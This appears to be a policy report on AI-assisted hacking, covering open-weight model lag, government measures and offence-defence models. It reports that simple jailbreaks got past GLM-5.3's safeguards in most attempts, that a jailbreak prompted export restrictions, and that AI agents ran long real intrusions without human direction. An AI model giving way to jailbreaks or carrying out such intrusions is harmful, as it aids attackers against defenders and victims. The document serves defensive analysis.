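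*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They also chose the attacks, and may know best how to defend Claude against them. The result is still plausible, because a determined user could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards even if they were much stronger.

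*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, the files that make up the model. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws, but few vendors could fix them and get the patches to customers in that time.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting access to a closed model can help only until an equally capable open-weight model is released. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines each model's results on several hacking tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the main scores in *The Epoch Brief*.

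| Model | Type | Release | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scores between closed models released in March and April, six to seven months before October. But GLM-5.3 was itself more than a month old by October, so the scores imply a lag of about four to six months from release to release. This second figure is more useful for estimating how long a new closed model's abilities will stay out of attackers' hands.

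That is close to AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks, but only one from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI gives the long-attack result less weight because it has fewer long tests.

All these estimates depend on the choice of tests. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the index scores come from only a few tests. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 seemed to have no lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives its score as 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. But GLM-5.3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits, which is closer to what an attacker needs.

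The lag has persisted even as the models have improved. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5 came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

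### What defenders can do in six months

Six months is a long time for a company that only has to install existing patches. Aspen Digital reports that organisations take a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of flaws under attack. Writing new patches takes much longer. At their recent pace, open-source maintainers would fix only about 600 of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog in six months. Anthropic admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

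The delay is most useful to defenders who have access to the restricted models. Defenders without access get an equally capable open-weight model on the same day attackers do. Marlow could spend the six months on work that doesn't need a leading model, such as reducing the permissions of its website's role, replacing permanent keys and practising an investigation with an open-weight model.

Software vendors can shorten the wait between writing a fix and delivering it. In a report listed under Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working exploits at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, which many attackers could afford.

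### What governments advise and what they require

Most government action on AI-assisted hacking has been advice. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on company boards to act within months, not years. They wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster and that defenders "must do the same".

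Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets the call as an admission that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from malicious users. Lawfare published the same argument and concluded that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and private systems. The agencies' advice fits that view, but it would also make sense if restrictions still delayed malicious users' access by a few months.

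Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary pledge, on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

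Some measures do carry legal force, though few of them concern who may use a model.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes call, June 2026 | Nobody | Urges boards to strengthen their defences |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nobody | Records promises on testing and alerts |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies | Sets up a review of new models that developers can choose to join |
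| US export restrictions, June 2026 | Anthropic, until the government lifted them | Cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| CISA's Directive 26-04, 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | Sets priorities for fixing flaws |
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general models | Requires testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Large AI developers | Requires published safety plans and incident reports |
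| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Everyone | Makes unauthorised access to computers a crime |

Of the measures described here, only the export restrictions directly stopped people from using a cyber-capable model. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later it announced Fable 5 for the public, with safeguards that sent some risky requests to a weaker model. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

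Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic then tested the jailbreak on other companies' less capable models, which indirectly cast doubt on the ban's value. The ban also interrupted defenders' work. Aspen Digital argues that organisations now have to plan for losing access to a model overnight, whether a government or the developer cuts them off.

The executive order, which CyberScoop described as scaled back, asks developers to share new models with the government for review up to 30 days before release. The review is voluntary, but developers may feel pressure to cooperate. OpenAI reportedly agreed with the government in late June to limit the release of GPT-5.6 until CAISI had tested it.

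The British law punishes intruders, whatever tools they used, and leaves decisions about releasing a model to its developer. The EU's AI Act, as written, goes further by requiring developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists large-scale cyberattacks as one example of such a risk. The European Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. The duties also apply to open-weight models that pose a systemic risk, but fining a developer can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

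Members of the US Congress introduced two bills on 23 July that would let the government restrict or shut down a model that threatened catastrophic harm. This power would work on a model that runs in its developer's data centres. That month, the US administration was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. A ban could keep American companies from using these models, even for defence, but it would not stop a criminal abroad from downloading one.

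## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Restricting the strongest models gives defenders a few months' head start. The value of that head start depends on which side gains more once both have the same tools. Most researchers who have studied the question expect AI to help attackers more at first, mainly because it speeds up finding flaws much more than delivering fixes. Many think defenders could gain the advantage later.

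### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance, an idea from military studies, compares how hard it is to attack with how hard it is to defend. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Withers (2025) applies a similar ratio to hacking in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. He adds that the balance varies with who is attacking whom, for what purpose and with which technology.

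Researchers could measure hackers' success by the cost of each successful attack, the share of attacks that succeed or the total harm. AI can raise some of these while lowering others. The table shows a hypothetical criminal group with and without AI, spending $100,000 a year in both cases.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cost of each attempt | $1,000 | $50 |
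| Successful attacks | 10 | 40 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 10% | 2% |
| Cost of each successful attack | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Total harm, at $50,000 a victim | $500,000 | $2 million |

The group has four times as many victims, even though defence would look five times better if judged only by the share of attacks that succeed. The published cases mostly provide evidence about the cost and speed of attacks, not the share that succeed.

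The National Academies found no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs in either attack or defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings of the balance, including stability between states. It argues that determining which side is ahead is probably less useful than finding technology and policies that help defenders. That is sensible advice for governments, but they would still need a way to measure whether their policies had worked.

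### Why attackers may gain first

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Berkeley and two other Californian universities, begins with the fact that defensive tools also help attackers. A model that finds flaws for a vendor can find them for an intruder, and one that writes tests for a patch can write exploits. This alone doesn't favour attackers, because defenders can also use attackers' tools, as penetration testers do. The case for an attacker's advantage therefore depends on differences in how the two sides can use the same tools.

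Mistakes have different consequences for attackers and defenders. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually repeat a failed attack, whereas a defender's faulty patch or false alarm can stop a business from working. Withers likewise expects unreliable AI to hurt defenders more, especially when their opponents don't care about collateral damage. Mistakes can still set attackers back. Claude's invented findings slowed the spies who used it in 2025, and a failed attempt can alert the victim.

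The National Academies emphasise the time that attack and defence take. AI can help attackers do work such as finding a flaw and writing an exploit in fewer, faster steps. Defenders also have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without breaking anything, which is harder to speed up. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this difference mathematically, assuming both sides have the same AI.

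Suppose an attacker and a defender each take ten days to find a flaw. The attacker then needs two days to write an exploit, while the defender needs two days to write a patch and 20 more to test and install it. If AI makes finding the flaw and writing the exploit or patch ten times faster, but testing and installation take as long as before, the attacker's total time falls from 12 days to 1.2, a tenfold speedup, while the defender's falls from 32 days to 21.2, a speedup of only about 1.5 times.

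Withers argues that computing costs could favour attackers. Running conventional security software on more code costs very little, which has helped defenders protect large systems. The strongest AI models cost money for every hour they run, and they often do better the longer they run. A defender might not be able to afford to search a whole system with them, while an attacker can search just one promising part.

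Falling prices weaken this argument. Withers himself notes that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, and AISLE's scan of FreeBSD shows that a wide search can already be cheap. A vendor can also search its code once on behalf of all its customers. The argument is therefore strongest for subtle flaws that only the newest models can find.

Withers considers full automation potentially the most destabilising change. Sophisticated operations have required months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour, which he thinks helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If agents could prepare an attack in hours, a government could time it to support a military operation. Agents that needed no outside instructions would also be harder to detect, because defenders often find intruders through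 their communication with whoever controls them. Since Withers wrote this, exploit_agent and OpenAI's test agents have carried out long stretches of real intrusions without human direction, though not against military targets.

An agent can be dangerous without being better than the best human hackers. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued that it only has to excel in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and they expect agents eventually to excel in all four. The evidence from the 2026 cases is strongest for speed and scale, since most of the attackers used familiar techniques on more targets or in less time. Scale alone can increase total harm even if most attempts fail, as in the example of the invented criminal group.

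Many of these analysts also repeat an old saying that defenders must protect everything while attackers need to succeed only once. This is a fair description of getting in, but an account with good barriers and alarms gives defenders several more chances to stop an intruder who is already inside. If defenders had a one-in-five chance of stopping the intruder at each of five stages, the intruder would complete all five only about a third of the time.

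### How defenders could gain later

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Software in the model contains a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is A × (N − D)/N. The table applies this formula to software with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

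| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and after that the defender benefits. At first the two sides tend to find different flaws, so the attacker can exploit those the defender has missed. Later the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is far more than twice as useful when complete as when half built, because an invader can go round half a wall.

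If AI acts like extra effort on both sides, the model predicts that attackers gain first and defenders later. Defenders gain only if they can find most of the flaws. Withers doubts they can, because complex software has a practically endless supply of flaws. If he is right, both sides could search much harder and still be in the upper rows of the table. Developers also keep adding code, which can introduce new flaws.

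Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a similar problem for attacks on AI systems. They assume that every repair works and that later updates don't undo it. If there are N possible attacks and testers have at least a chance ε of finding each open one in every round, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough to bring this bound below 1%. But if new attacks keep becoming possible, defenders may eventually fix every attack but still have some open at any given time. The same probably applies to ordinary software, where defenders would have to remove flaws faster than developers add them.

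AI could help defenders prevent flaws as well as find them. Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine tools that find and repair flaws before software is released, and eventually companies that patch a vendor's product without waiting for the vendor. They call these ideas speculation and note that unofficial patches raise questions about correctness and liability. Guo and colleagues hope that AI will reduce the work needed for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a program has certain properties. Verifying one small operating system core, seL4, took specialists tens of person-years.

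The National Academies see another long-term advantage in defenders' ability to observe their own systems much better than outsiders can. AI could turn occasional audits into continuous checks for misconfigurations as well as software flaws. Marlow Parcels could have an agent review every role each night, using permissions that an intruder would first have to steal.

The balance also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that overlap favours defenders, and they suggest that automated tools may increase it. Guo and colleagues suggest that randomness in AI models could instead lead the two sides to different flaws. Even complete overlap helps defenders less than the 2019 model implies, because attackers can keep using a flaw until the fix reaches users. The model treats a flaw as harmless once both sides have found it.

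### A race to find and fix one flaw

A second simple model includes this delay. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at rate a per day and defenders find it at rate d per day. A rate of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance each day. After defenders find the flaw, a fix takes T days to reach users. Attackers never exploit the flaw if they haven't found it by the time the fix arrives.

For that to happen, the defenders must find the flaw first, which has a chance of d/(a + d). The attackers must then fail to find it during the next T days, which has a chance of e^(−aT). The overall chance is therefore:

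d/(a + d) × e^(−aT)

The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates for real software.

| Situation | a | d | T | Chance attackers never get to exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.01 | 30 days | 37% |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 0.01 | 0.1 | 30 days | 67% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 days | 2.5% |
| Both search faster, defenders by 100 times | 0.1 | 1 | 30 days | 4.5% |
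| Both search ten times faster and fixes speed up too | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 days | 37% |

When both sides speed up tenfold, each still has an even chance of finding a flaw first. But defenders lose ground because attackers can do ten times as much searching during the 30-day wait. Even if defenders found every flaw instantly, they would protect against only about 5% of them. Restoring the original 37% would require cutting the wait tenfold too, to three days.

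The model also shows how early access could help defenders. If both sides will eventually search ten times faster, but defenders get the better AI 30 days before attackers, the chance of protecting the flaw rises from 2.5% to 37%. With a 60-day lead it is about 66%, and a longer lead adds almost nothing.

*The Oracle's Gambit* reaches a similar conclusion with a game in which an AI developer decides when to release a model to each side. Giving defenders early access is the developer's best choice in 80–95% of simulated cases. Those percentages depend on inputs the researchers obtained with the help of language models, so they support the conclusion less strongly than the basic argument about delay does.

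### What the model leaves out

The model covers one flaw at a time and assumes defenders can fix any number of flaws in 30 days each. Glasswing's growing backlog suggests they can't. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue and finds that faster discovery alone is not enough, because when reports arrive faster than people can handle them, sorting gets worse and flaws stay open longer. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of attackers interested in a flaw can also grow while it remains unpatched, so a long wait would be more dangerous than the simple formula implies.

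Patches also reveal flaws to attackers. Suppose defenders spend ten days preparing a patch in private and users take 20 more days to install it. If the public patch makes attackers ten times more likely to find the flaw each day, the defenders' chance of success in the first row falls from 37% to about 6%. Most of the risk then comes after the vendor releases the patch, so shortening the installation period would help more than writing the patch faster.

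In another respect, the model is too pessimistic. It counts every flaw that attackers could exploit, but they use very few, according to Google's figures. An exploit may also achieve little if the victim has narrow permissions and good alarms. In simulations by Majumdar and Chavan, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making it less likely, which can still be worth paying for.

The model's largest omission for cloud customers is that many intruders, including the one in the eight-minute AWS takeover, don't need a software flaw. They can use leaked keys and overbroad permissions, which the customer has to find but can often correct in minutes without waiting for anyone else. Defenders may therefore fare better against these intrusions than the model suggests, provided they look for misconfigurations before an intruder does.

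### Early evidence from Project Glasswing

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used Project Glasswing to study what happens when only some defenders have a better model. He compared 13 large American organisations that received Mythos Preview early with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude.

Organisations with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before, an increase of about 36 a month each. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. That suggests large vendors have enough staff to avoid the backlog that volunteers face, although Mosk could not observe when users installed the fixes.

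He found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure had been 1.4%, and it fell by about two thirds relative to the comparison firms. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure.

However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a company discloses more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share exploited must fall by more than half. The study is good evidence that extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but it doesn't show that defenders prevented any attacks. Mosk thinks the pattern fits defenders finding flaws that attackers had not yet found. If so, the number of exploited flaws should eventually fall as attackers run out of easy ones, but the study covers only the first months of the programme.

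Mosk acknowledges other weaknesses in the comparison. Anthropic chose the participants, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. He found a similar fall in the share of exploited flaws in a second comparison, with large firms outside China, but had to end that comparison before Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

Official assessments have been more pessimistic. Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that vendors were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Dave Chismon of the NCSC still expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. His forecast is compatible with the lack of a comparable rise, because attackers may take time to adopt new tools. But defenders gained some time during the summer, so an immediate surge in successful attacks was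 not inevitable.

### Large cloud providers and small organisations

AI may help large providers while harming small customers. AWS, Google and Microsoft had early access to Mythos, and they employ many people who can check its findings. When they fix a service they run, the fix reaches every customer at once, so in the model's terms they can increase d and reduce T together.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that the largest organisations have the most to gain from automated defence. Security vendors have a particular advantage because they can train defensive models on data from all their clients. The paper also predicts that attackers will exploit slow, compliance-driven organisations before they adopt AI.

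*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on what it calls "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. According to Guo and colleagues, hospital systems take an average of 471 days to deploy a fix. Even if AI didn't speed up attackers at all, and both search rates stayed at the original 0.01, the chance of protecting a flaw with a 471-day wait would be less than half a percent, compared with 37% for a 30-day wait.

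Small organisations may also lose the protection of being unprofitable targets. If a criminal expects to collect $2,000 from attacking a firm like Marlow, an attack that requires $5,000 of skilled labour would lose money, but one that costs $500 would make a profit. As the cost falls, attackers can profit from victims they used to ignore, even if those victims' defences haven't changed.

Renting more services from a large provider can reduce this disadvantage. If Marlow replaces its own database with one that its cloud provider runs, the provider takes over the patching, but Marlow still has to manage the permissions. Renting also makes more companies dependent on the same provider, whose mistakes then affect all of them.

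Mosk found another indirect benefit for organisations without access to Mythos. Some outside researchers had searched only the Glasswing organisations' code before the programme began. Afterwards, they reported 57% fewer flaws in that code but roughly 2.5 times as many in other companies' software. They seem to have moved to software where Mythos gave them less competition. This helps users of that software, but it doesn't fix a small company's own misconfigurations.

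The same inequality exists between countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) likens countries that cannot access the strongest models to trailing-edge organisations. High prices, poor infrastructure or another government's export decision could leave a country's defenders without tools that its adversaries have.

### Whether this is an arms race

Governments both attack and defend, and some of the competition between them is an arms race, in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Withers describes Chinese programmes to automate finding and exploiting flaws, and an American policy of keeping a presence inside adversaries' networks. Each government can reasonably see the other's progress as a threat and a reason to invest more.

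The comparison fits Marlow and a criminal less well. Marlow doesn't threaten the criminal, who can move to another target if Marlow improves its defences. Both may rent the same AI model, so a new release can strengthen them on the same day. Which of them has the advantage then depends on who gets access first and how quickly each can act on what the model finds.

Software flaws also differ from weapons because a defender can remove them. Building more missiles doesn't destroy a rival's missiles, but a patch removes a flaw for every attacker once users have installed it. More effort on both sides could therefore leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict will happen when defenders find most of the flaws. Most companies face something closer to a series of separate races, each over one flaw or one leaked credential.

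The rivalry between AI developers is closer to an arms race. Withers warns that commercial and geopolitical competition could push them to release models before properly assessing the risks. This competition could also shorten the time defenders have with a new model before attackers get one as good.
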